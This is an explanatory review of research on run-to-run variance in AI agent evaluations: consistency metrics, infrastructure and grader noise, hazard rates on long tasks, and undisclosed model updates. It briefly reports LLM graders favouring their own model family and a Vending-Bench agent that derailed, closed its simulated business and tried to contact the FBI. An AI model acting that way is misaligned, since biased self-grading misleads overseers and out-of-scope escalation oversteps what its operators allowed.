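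Training can change an agent's consistency. Milletarì and Kundu compared one of the Thinkingbox models, Qwen3.8-27B, before and after reinforcement learning on similar tasks. Its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, but neither pass@5 nor pass@20 changed significantly. The training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

Despite that 9-point improvement, the observed success rate fell on 126 tasks, while it rose on 291 and stayed the same on 90. Each version had 20 runs per task, so many of these changes are noise. Milletarì and Kundu count 164 tasks on which the 95% interval for the change excludes zero, whereas chance alone would produce about 25.

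### One number for consistency

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose that researchers report an intraclass correlation next to accuracy. Psychologists and medical researchers use this measure to check whether repeated measurements agree. For agents it is

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-task variance, the spread of success probabilities over different tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average within-task variance. An ICC of 1 means that the agent always gets the same outcome on the same task. An ICC of 0 means that all tasks have the same success probability, so knowing the task doesn't help to predict the outcome.

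The researchers ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that tests reasoning and tool use. On the easiest of its three levels, the ICC was 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.77 for GPT-5. On the middle level it was 0.66 and 0.75, and on the hardest it was 0.30 and 0.63. Across several models on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.71.

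Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the hardest level that GPT-5 is both more accurate and more consistent than GPT-4o. They also argue that people choosing between agents should trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. But the ICC is a proportion, and it can be low simply because the between-task variance is small. On the hardest questions, GPT-5 had more within-task variance than GPT-4o despite its higher ICC. The total variance of a pass-or-fail outcome with mean $\mu$ is $\mu(1-\mu)$. GPT-4o answered 6.6% of these questions correctly, so its total variance was 0.062, of which 70%, or 0.043, was within tasks. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly, so its total variance was 0.247, of which 37%, or 0.092, was within tasks.

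Two runs of GPT-4o disagreed on about 9% of the hardest questions, and two runs of GPT-5 on about 18%. GPT-4o was more repeatable because it nearly always failed. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) also depends on the benchmark, since adding some very easy and some very hard tasks raises it without any change in the agent. The researchers recommend also publishing the within-task variance, so that readers can tell whether a higher ICC comes from the agent or from the mix of tasks.

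Their within-task variance reflects the grading and the time limit as well as the agent's own choices, because a language model graded the answers and a question that took longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong. They also found that the ICC stabilizes only after about 8 to 16 repetitions per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning.

### Different actions, same verdict

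Two runs that both fail can do different things. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that order tests, medication and referrals in MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system. They ran 50 tasks five times each with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7. Across these 1,000 runs, they compared the orders the agents placed as well as the benchmark's pass/fail results.

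At temperature 0.7, Llama placed an order in at least one of its five runs on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs and none in others. On 28 it changed the medical code, the recorded value, the medication or the dose. The benchmark scored all five runs the same on 22 of the 43 tasks, so the scores alone would not show that the orders on those tasks varied.

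Repeated runs differed less at lower temperature. Among the tasks with orders, two runs of Llama placed different orders 33% of the time at temperature 0.05 and 78% of the time at 0.7. For Qwen, the figures were 8% and 29%.

On 38 tasks across both models and temperatures, the agent placed different orders from run to run but got the same verdict every time. It failed every run on 36 of them, and on the other two only the label next to an identical code varied. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that their results show inconsistent failure, and that showing inconsistent success would require stronger models. Inconsistent failure still matters, because a missing referral affects a patient differently from a wrong dose.

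On 12 of the 43 tasks, Llama sent orders to different addresses in different runs. The researchers tried both kinds of address on the actual record server, which accepted an order at one and rejected the same order at the other. MedAgentBench never carries out the orders, so it reports success in either case, which gave the agent no chance to notice the error and try again.

The experiment also isolates the effect of token sampling. The records never changed, a fixed program did the grading, and a single local GPU handled one request at a time. In a separate test of this set-up, repeated calls at temperature 0 gave identical text. When other requests shared the GPU, the text varied in four of 12 test conditions, as He's account of batch size predicts. The main experiment had no such interference, so sampling alone was enough to change the orders.

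### The environment's share

In most studies the environment varies too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The engineers kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and tried six limits on memory and processing power. Under the strictest limit, each task got exactly the resources the benchmark recommends, and the system killed any container that exceeded them even for a moment. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under this limit and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a limit.

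Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount cut errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but didn't significantly change the success rate, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points, because the extra memory made some new approaches possible. On a task that involves fitting a statistical model, for example, some models first install several large Python packages, which uses up a small memory allowance before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

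The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

These are systematic differences between set-ups, so more runs will not average them out. Two laboratories could test the same agent thousands of times and still disagree by several points because one rents larger machines. Random crashes within one set-up also add to the variation between runs. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but they did not measure the effect. They advise scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

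Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to recalibrate version 4.0 of the benchmark. They ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that don't affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks with unclear instructions or unreliable checks, and removed eight others. They report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0 but do not say how much less the scores vary. Claude Sonnet 5 still reached the time limit occasionally, and its running times varied widely, which can turn a success into a failure on any benchmark with a time limit.

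A simulated user is another part of the environment that changes between runs. In Thinkingbox, GPT-5.4-mini plays the user at a temperature of 0.3, and only the opening request is fixed. In 39% of 15,000 sampled conversations, the user wrote nothing after that request, so its wording cannot explain all the differences between runs. The simulated user can also mislead the agent. Two language models audited 19,390 of its later messages and flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory facts, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flagged messages.

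### The grader's share

A language model grader can give the same trajectory different grades, and regrading the same trajectories measures this variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did so for a benchmark of 258 tasks in which a simulated user sends the agent images, such as product photographs, and asks it to act on what they show. Across three repeats of the whole benchmark, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Grading one fixed set of trajectories per model three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79.

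Ma and colleagues conclude that both sources of noise are small, and the models' ranking did not change in the repeated runs. The gaps between the stronger and weaker groups of models are much larger than one percentage point. But GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 both scored 41.5% in the main results, so a point of noise could put either one ahead.

Three repetitions are also too few to measure spread reliably. For Kimi 2.6, regrading alone appeared to cause more variation than complete new runs. This must be chance from the small sample, because complete runs include grading. A standard deviation of 0.70 points measured from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 4.4 points. If the tasks were as unstable as those in the coding study, the standard deviation over 258 tasks would be about 2.1 points, which is within this range, so the results do not contradict each other.

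Changing the grader affected scores much more than repetition did. Ma and colleagues normally used Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the grader. When they switched to the open-weight Qwen 3.5-397B, every agent's score rose by 3 to 12 points, though the ranking stayed nearly the same. Qwen's scores were also higher than those of a third grader, Gemini 3.0 Flash, by an average of 6.8 points for agents from Qwen's own family and 1.3 points for other agents.

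Podivilov and colleagues saw a similar bias when GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same contests between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. The judges chose different winners in 23% of comparisons, made up of 18% in which each chose its own family's agent and 5% in which each chose the other's. Regrading with the same model would not reveal this bias, because the model would favour the same side every time.

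## Do longer runs vary more?

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, and agents succeed less often on them. But outcomes don't necessarily vary more between repeated runs. If a task is so long that the agent nearly always fails, two runs will nearly always both fail. How much outcomes vary depends on how the risk of failure changes during a run, and on whether the result is pass/fail or a quantity such as money.

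### Hazard and survival

The hazard is the probability that a run fails at the next step or in the next hour, given that it has not failed so far. The survival curve $S(t)$ gives the probability that a run has not failed by time $t$. If $h_j$ is the hazard at step $j$, then

$$S(t) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t)$$

The direct way to estimate a hazard is to start many runs of one task and, for each period, divide the number that fail by the number still running when the period began. If 100 runs start, 10 fail in the first hour and 9 fail in the second, the hazard is 10% in both hours, because only 90 runs entered the second. A run that reaches the time limit without failing is censored, meaning we know only that it had not failed by then. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to episodes that end when an agent first makes a "claim", and censors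 agents that have not made one by step 20.

Most evidence on agents' hazard rates is less direct. The research organisation METR measures how long each task in a large collection takes a human, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's 50% time horizon. The resulting curve of success rate against task length compares different tasks, each at one length, and does not follow runs from hour to hour.

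### The half-life proposal

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's results fit a constant hazard for each minute a human would need. The reasoning is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, the agent must succeed at all of them, and each carries its own independent risk. With a constant hazard, every factor in the product above is the same, so survival decays exponentially. Writing $\lambda$ for the hazard per minute,

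$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

$T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That implies a hazard of 0.693/59, or about 1.2% per human-minute. The model should succeed on 25% of tasks that take a human 118 minutes and on 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate should be 80% on 19-minute tasks and 99% on 51-second tasks. METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 19, given the noise.

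However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on these results, gives 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons across models. With a constant hazard, they would be 3.1 times shorter. Agents therefore fail more often on fairly short tasks than their half-lives imply, which is what would happen if the hazard started high and then fell.

### Why a falling curve can mislead

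Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), abandoned the constant hazard after a reanalysis of METR's data with a Weibull curve:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ the shape. The hazard is constant if $k=1$, falls over time if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. The estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, changing $k$ from 1 to 0.6 shortens the 99% horizon from 51 seconds to 3 seconds. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls horizons at that level of reliability deeply uncertain.

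A more basic problem with reading a falling hazard from these curves is that the overall hazard can fall even when the hazard on each task doesn't change. Suppose an agent works on two kinds of task in equal numbers, with a constant hazard of 10% per hour on one kind and 50% on the other. Over both kinds, 30% of runs fail in the first hour. Most of those are on the harder tasks, so the remaining runs are mostly on the easier ones, and the overall hazard drops to 24% in the second hour and 19% in the third.

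Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that better measurement of the curve cannot rule it out. If an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as METR typically finds, METR's curve is compatible with both a constant hazard on every task and a rising one.

Repeated runs can help to tell these apart. Two separate one-hour runs face the hazard of the first hour twice, while one two-hour run faces the first hour and then the second. If the hazard is constant, the chance that both short runs succeed equals the chance that the long run succeeds. If the second hour is more dangerous than the first, the long run does worse. In Zhao's Weibull model, the probability that two runs of length $t$ both succeed is

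$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

With $k=2$, for example, two successes on one-hour tasks are as likely as one success on a task of about 85 minutes.

Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's run data and found no model with a statistically clear fall in the hazard. In the older release, all five frontier models showed a rise. Runs launched together might agree because they share a server or other conditions, which would look like a rising hazard, but the result held when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The result was weaker in the newer release, where three of the five frontier models that could be compared across batches showed a rise, and none of ten did when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times came from actual attempts.

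The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. The data would look the same if longer tasks were harder from the start, in ways that the time humans take doesn't capture. To settle the question, researchers would have to run one task at several lengths, many times at each length.

### Minutes or tool calls?

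The shape of the decline also depends on how length is measured. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three repeats and two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. It split the tasks into four equal groups by estimated human time. In the standard scaffold, average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on tasks of over 2 hours.

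They conclude that success falls faster as tasks get longer than a constant hazard predicts. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks are four times as long, a constant hazard predicts that it would solve $0.758^4$, or 33%, of them, but it solved 22.2%. However, DeepSeek V3 solved 85% of long tasks, more than the 74% that the same calculation predicts.

The factor of four is also far too small if length is measured in human time. A two-hour task is 24 times as long as a five-minute one, so a constant risk of failure per minute of human time would reduce DeepSeek V3's success rate from 92.9% on short tasks to at most 17% on very long ones. It solved 79.8% of the very long tasks, so by this measure success falls much more slowly than the half-life proposal predicts.

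Neither human time nor the number of tool calls is clearly the right measure of run length. In the study's pilot, document tasks that take a human 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks of similar human length needed 15 to 25. If agents fail because of mistakes in individual steps, tool calls are the more natural unit. This would also help explain why scores for partly completed work halved between short and very long programming tasks but barely changed for document processing.

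### Errors that persist and errors that agents repair

A mistaken belief from step 10 stays in the agent's input and can still influence step 200, which should raise the chance of failure at later steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 trajectories, most with a human-verified label for each step. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, those figures rose to 40.4% and 58.1%. Errors that didn't follow from earlier ones made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third.

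These numbers show that errors cluster, but clustering alone does not make the hazard rise indefinitely. If each step depended only on the one before it, a streak of wrong steps would last 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. The share of wrong steps would soon level off at about 5% and 11%, respectively. Part of the clustering may come from hard tasks, where the agent is likely to get any step wrong.

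Agents also repair mistakes, which lowers the hazard. Rahman and colleagues found that 30.5% of runs with a mistake still solved the task, which they count as a recovery. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. They attribute the gap to feedback. A failing test exposes a programming error even if the agent missed it, and a passing test confirms the repair. Agents using a computer noticed their mistakes more often but had less help fixing them.

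The hazard can also fall because bad runs fail early, leaving the good ones to continue. GLM-4.5 Air, one of the stronger models that Khanal and colleagues tested, failed a third of the very long tasks. A quarter of all its runs on those tasks ended before it had completed the first subtask, which accounts for most of its failures. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that errors persist from step to step, but it could also be that the start of a run is riskier than the rest. These runs may not have failed early, though, because an agent can spend many steps repeating itself on the first subtask.

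*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines where errors entered 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together, mostly to answer research questions. In the larger of the paper's two collections, the fatal error began a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure became visible, but the agents acted on that evidence in only seven. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

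This supports the idea that errors enter early and persist, but it doesn't show that the hazard falls. Calculating a hazard also requires knowing how many runs were still healthy at each point, including those that eventually succeeded. Failed runs can also continue long after the error, which makes the error's origin look earlier as a share of the run. A language model annotated the runs, and in 59% of those where its choice of origin could be compared with the decisive mistake marked by humans, the two were within one step of each other.

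The results also depend on what counts as failure. The hazard of making a fatal mistake may be highest near the start of a run, while the hazard of visibly failing is highest near the end.

### Pass/fail outcomes spread most at 50%

The chance that two runs disagree, $2p(1-p)$, peaks when the success probability $p$ is one half. If $p$ falls as runs get longer, disagreement rises at first and then falls. The table shows this for an agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of one hour.

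| Task length | Success | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 27% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 38% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 0.8% |

A better agent with a half-life of eight hours would be least predictable on eight-hour tasks. Whether outcomes vary more or less on longer tasks therefore depends on the agent as well as the task.

Khanal and colleagues tried to measure the effect of length with a "variance amplification factor". They calculated each task's success rate, then divided the variance of these rates across the long and very long tasks by the variance across the short and medium ones. The factor was between 2.37 and 2.60 for the four strongest models and at most 1.26 for the other six. They describe it as a measure of whether longer tasks amplify variation between runs, and conclude that a high value is a sign of capability.

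The factor mostly follows from the success rates. The last column of this table divides $p(1-p)$ for the longer tasks by $p(1-p)$ for the shorter ones, using only each group's average success rate $p$.

| Model | Success, short and medium | Success, long and very long | Published factor | Ratio of $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.49 | 2.24 |
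| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Variance is highest at a 50% success rate, so it rises when a model drops from 94% to 83% and falls when a model drops from 18% to 5%.

The factor also measures variance across tasks, which can be large even if every repeat of a task gives the same result. An agent that always solved the same 93.3% of the shorter tasks and the same 83.2% of the longer ones would have identical results in every run, yet its factor would be 2.24. The three repeats of each task could provide a rough estimate of within-task variance in each bucket, which would answer the question more directly. Without that estimate, the advice from Khanal and colleagues to prefer models with a high factor has little support beyond the success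 rates.

### Variance as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on tasks that included multiple-choice questions and the coding benchmark SWE-bench. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

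Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can be high even when outcomes hardly vary. Take a single unit test that an agent's code passes with probability $p$. The error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the share of variance is $p$. An agent that passes the test 99% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 99%. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, makes a similar point with a model whose bias and variance are both tiny. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that the measure describes the relative contribution of variance and is separate from the overall error. The team revised its blog post to make this explicit.

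The study's second comparison is better evidence about length. For each question, Hägele and colleagues split the samples at the median length. Variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer samples, while accuracy was similar in both groups. If total error was also about the same, the longer samples had a larger amount of variance too.

Even so, length may not be the cause. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of reasoning can plausibly justify fewer of the possible answers than a long one, so the difference would come from the questions. In coding, an unusual approach may itself require more actions. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The evidence therefore links unusually long attempts to more varied results, but doesn't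 show that making an attempt longer causes the variation.

### Money can keep spreading

The variance of a running total can keep growing as a run gets longer, whereas the variance of a pass/fail outcome has a maximum. Suppose one run of a simulated shop earns $20 a day while another stops selling and pays a daily fee of $2. The gap between them grows by $22 every day. Even if no run breaks down and each day's profit varies independently, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of days, so it doubles when the run is four times as long.

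*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. Each model ran five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and lasted 5 to 10 hours of real time.

The models are now old, but their runs still show how widely results can vary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean net worth, $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476. Only three of its five runs made money. The other two must have ended with between $476 and $500, so the three profitable runs averaged about $3,375, and the mean describes neither group well. One person who tried the task for five hours reached $844, though a single attempt can't show how much people vary.

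In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent believed its orders had arrived when they had not yet, so it could not restock the machine. It decided to close the business, and when the daily fee kept appearing, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found that every model had runs that derailed because the agent misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in loops, and that agents rarely recovered. Some of the variation between runs also came from the simulation, which added random noise to sales and used a language model to write the suppliers' replies.

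Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, says the score is each model's average final balance over five runs. The benchmark's makers estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, and Epoch AI says even the top models earn only a small fraction of that. Averaging five runs also hides differences between them, like those in the first version, where two of Sonnet's runs made nothing.

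### When the scaffold shortens the history

When a scaffold summarises a long history, the summary could raise the hazard by leaving out something the agent still needs, such as an instruction never to touch a certain folder. It could also lower the hazard by leaving out a false belief that had been misleading the agent.

In Vending-Bench, the model normally saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could save notes and look them up. Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between breakdowns and the moment when this window filled, and concluded that memory limits were not the cause. This finding is evidence against a sudden jump in the risk of a breakdown when the agent first loses old text. But with five runs per model, they could have missed a modest effect. The finding also doesn't rule out harm from forgetting something important much later.

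Khanal and colleagues tested a different kind of memory, a scratchpad for the agent's notes, which one of their two scaffolds inserted into every prompt. They judged that the scratchpad hurt six of the ten models on long and very long tasks and made no real difference to the other four. Kimi K2.5 lost the most, with its average score for partly completed work falling from 0.85 to 0.71. The notes were added to the normal history, and writing them used up limited steps and tokens. The experiment therefore shows that extra notes can hurt performance, but it didn't test replacing the history with a summary.

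To measure that, researchers could save the state of many runs just before the scaffold writes a summary. They could then continue each run several times with the full history and several times with the summary, and compare how often the two groups fail. Neither study did this.

### Runs that last for days

Most of these measurements come from short runs. The software-engineering and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200. Khanal and colleagues stopped runs after 70 steps at most, even on tasks that would take a human more than two hours. Wang and colleagues used two sets of runs, with medians of 33 and 10 steps. Vending-Bench has far longer runs, which took hours, but only five per model. None of these studies reports repeated runs that each lasted a full day of real time.

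Extrapolating from shorter runs is risky because different hazards can fit the same short-run data. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its attempts at a ten-hour task, and someone extends the task to 72 hours of similar work. With a constant hazard, 0.7% of runs would succeed. If the hazard falls over time, as in the Weibull fit that persuaded Ord ($k=0.6$), about 10% would. If it rises with $k=1.5$, close to the median estimate in Zhao's main analysis of METR's newer data, about one run in 650,000 would succeed.

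Runs that last for days can also have problems that a few hours of simulation would not reveal, such as passwords expiring, colleagues editing the same files, or the provider changing the model mid-run.

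## What if the model behind the name changes?

Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is only if the agent stays the same. A company that hosts a model can change the system between two runs, or during one, and keep the same name. A researcher who doesn't know about the change may mistake its effect for chance.

### Changes that leave the name alone

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call a change to a deployed system silent if the provider doesn't publicly tie it to a named version and date. It can affect any of these:

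- Weights: the provider trains the model further, or replaces it with a smaller model trained to imitate it.
- Quantisation: the provider stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but shifts the model's scores.
- System prompt: the provider edits its own instructions, which come before the user's.
- Safety classifiers: the provider adjusts separate programs that block some requests and replies. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, filters content by default for OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter.
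- Routing: the provider changes the rules that decide which server or model handles a request.
- Reasoning budget: the provider changes how much the model may think before it answers.

In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking could make the program look frozen. It announced the change inside the program, and most users kept the new default until Anthropic reversed it on April 7.

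The second change, on March 26, was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop.

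The idle-session bug is the most worrying for anyone who studies long runs. It appeared only after an hour's pause, so short test tasks would not have triggered it. It got past human and automated code review and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. The company admits the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

An agent's performance can depend heavily on whether it has access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, in a scaffold that discarded its reasoning and cut off the oldest part of the history. Changing these two settings tripled the same model's score.

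None of the three Claude Code changes affected Anthropic's API, so a programmer who called Opus 4.6 directly would have noticed nothing. A colleague using the same model in Claude Code would have gotten worse results. To avoid this, the colleague would have had to pin the version of Claude Code as well as the model version.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot identifier, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, names one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name whose underlying model version can change. According to OpenAI's developer guide, `gpt-5.6` is an alias that routes requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`.

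For example, DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` has been available since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. DeepSeek listed these upgrades in its release notes, but a researcher who ran the same script at the start and end of that period would still have tested two different models.

You can't always tell from a model's name whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias. A date usually indicates a snapshot, but since the Claude 4.6 generation Anthropic has also used names without dates for snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall report this in one passage but give `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias in another.

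Even a true snapshot may fix only the model's weights. Customers can't see whether the provider has changed the routing or the safety classifiers around the model, and the version named in the API's reply is only the provider's own report.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven services that host models from several developers. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, safety evaluations and retirement, plus four more for hosts. One person scored them using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the companies independently.

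The nine companies averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual counts are more informative than the totals, because the totals combine quite different things.

| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety evaluations | 7 |
| A documented way to fix a snapshot | 5 |
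| A list of which snapshot each alias stands for | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the fixed snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to tie a served response to a specific safety evaluation | 0 |

Eight of the nine keep a changelog, but mostly for launches and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) document changes in how existing models behave.

The system card for OpenAI's GPT-5, the report that accompanied its release, gives safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` but doesn't identify which of the dated snapshots in the API produced them. Anthropic came closest to linking its evaluations to the model it serves, because it says that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

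Comparisons between system cards have the same problem. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 says that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. If an older model's score changes from one card to the next, readers can't tell whether the model changed or its score just varied between runs.

A low score is evidence of poor disclosure. It doesn't show that a company changes its models often or hides anything. Better disclosure is technically possible. The hosting service Replicate identifies each version of a model by a hash, a code computed from its contents, and keeps old versions available. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the hash.

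### Detecting a change from outside

Customers can also test for changes themselves. They collect outputs at two different times, measure the difference, and calculate how often a difference at least that large would occur if the model had not changed. Sampling and rounding make even an unchanged model's outputs vary, so a useful test has to distinguish real changes from this variation.

An early and widely cited example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2023). It found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had improved on some tasks and got worse on others between two releases several months apart, as Dima, Foulds and colleagues recount in *You've Changed* (2025). The releases were openly different versions, so the study shows why users should specify a fixed snapshot, but it is not evidence that snapshots change.

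Dima and colleagues' own method needs only text. They had pairs of models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, then compared features such as word count, sentiment and perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to an older model, GPT-2. Their test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

Here $F_1(x)$ is the share of texts in the first sample whose value is at most $x$, and $F_2(x)$ is the same for the second sample. For perplexity, $D$ was 0.365 between OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and its successor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Between two samples of 11,000 texts from the same model, $D$ was never more than 0.015.

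A provider may also replace the model while someone is still collecting a sample. To imitate this, the researchers mixed texts from the two models. With 22,000 texts per sample, the test could distinguish a mixture with 1% of the successor's texts from one with 5%, but could not distinguish 0% from 1%. A four-point difference in the mixture should produce a gap of $0.04 \times 0.365$, or about 0.015, just above the 0.013 needed for significance at the 5% level. A one-point difference produces a gap of only 0.004, and each sample would need over 250,000 texts for that gap to be significant. The two models were also quite different, so a subtle update would be harder to detect.

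*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper way to detect a change in the model. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The method sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply and records these values. Rounding makes them fluctuate, so the method averages each token's value over ten requests from each of two periods and measures how far the averages differ. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

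The researchers tested this on 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They had fine-tuned the models, removed some of the weights or added random noise. The method could detect even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation, though a lighter kind of fine-tuning was harder to detect. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

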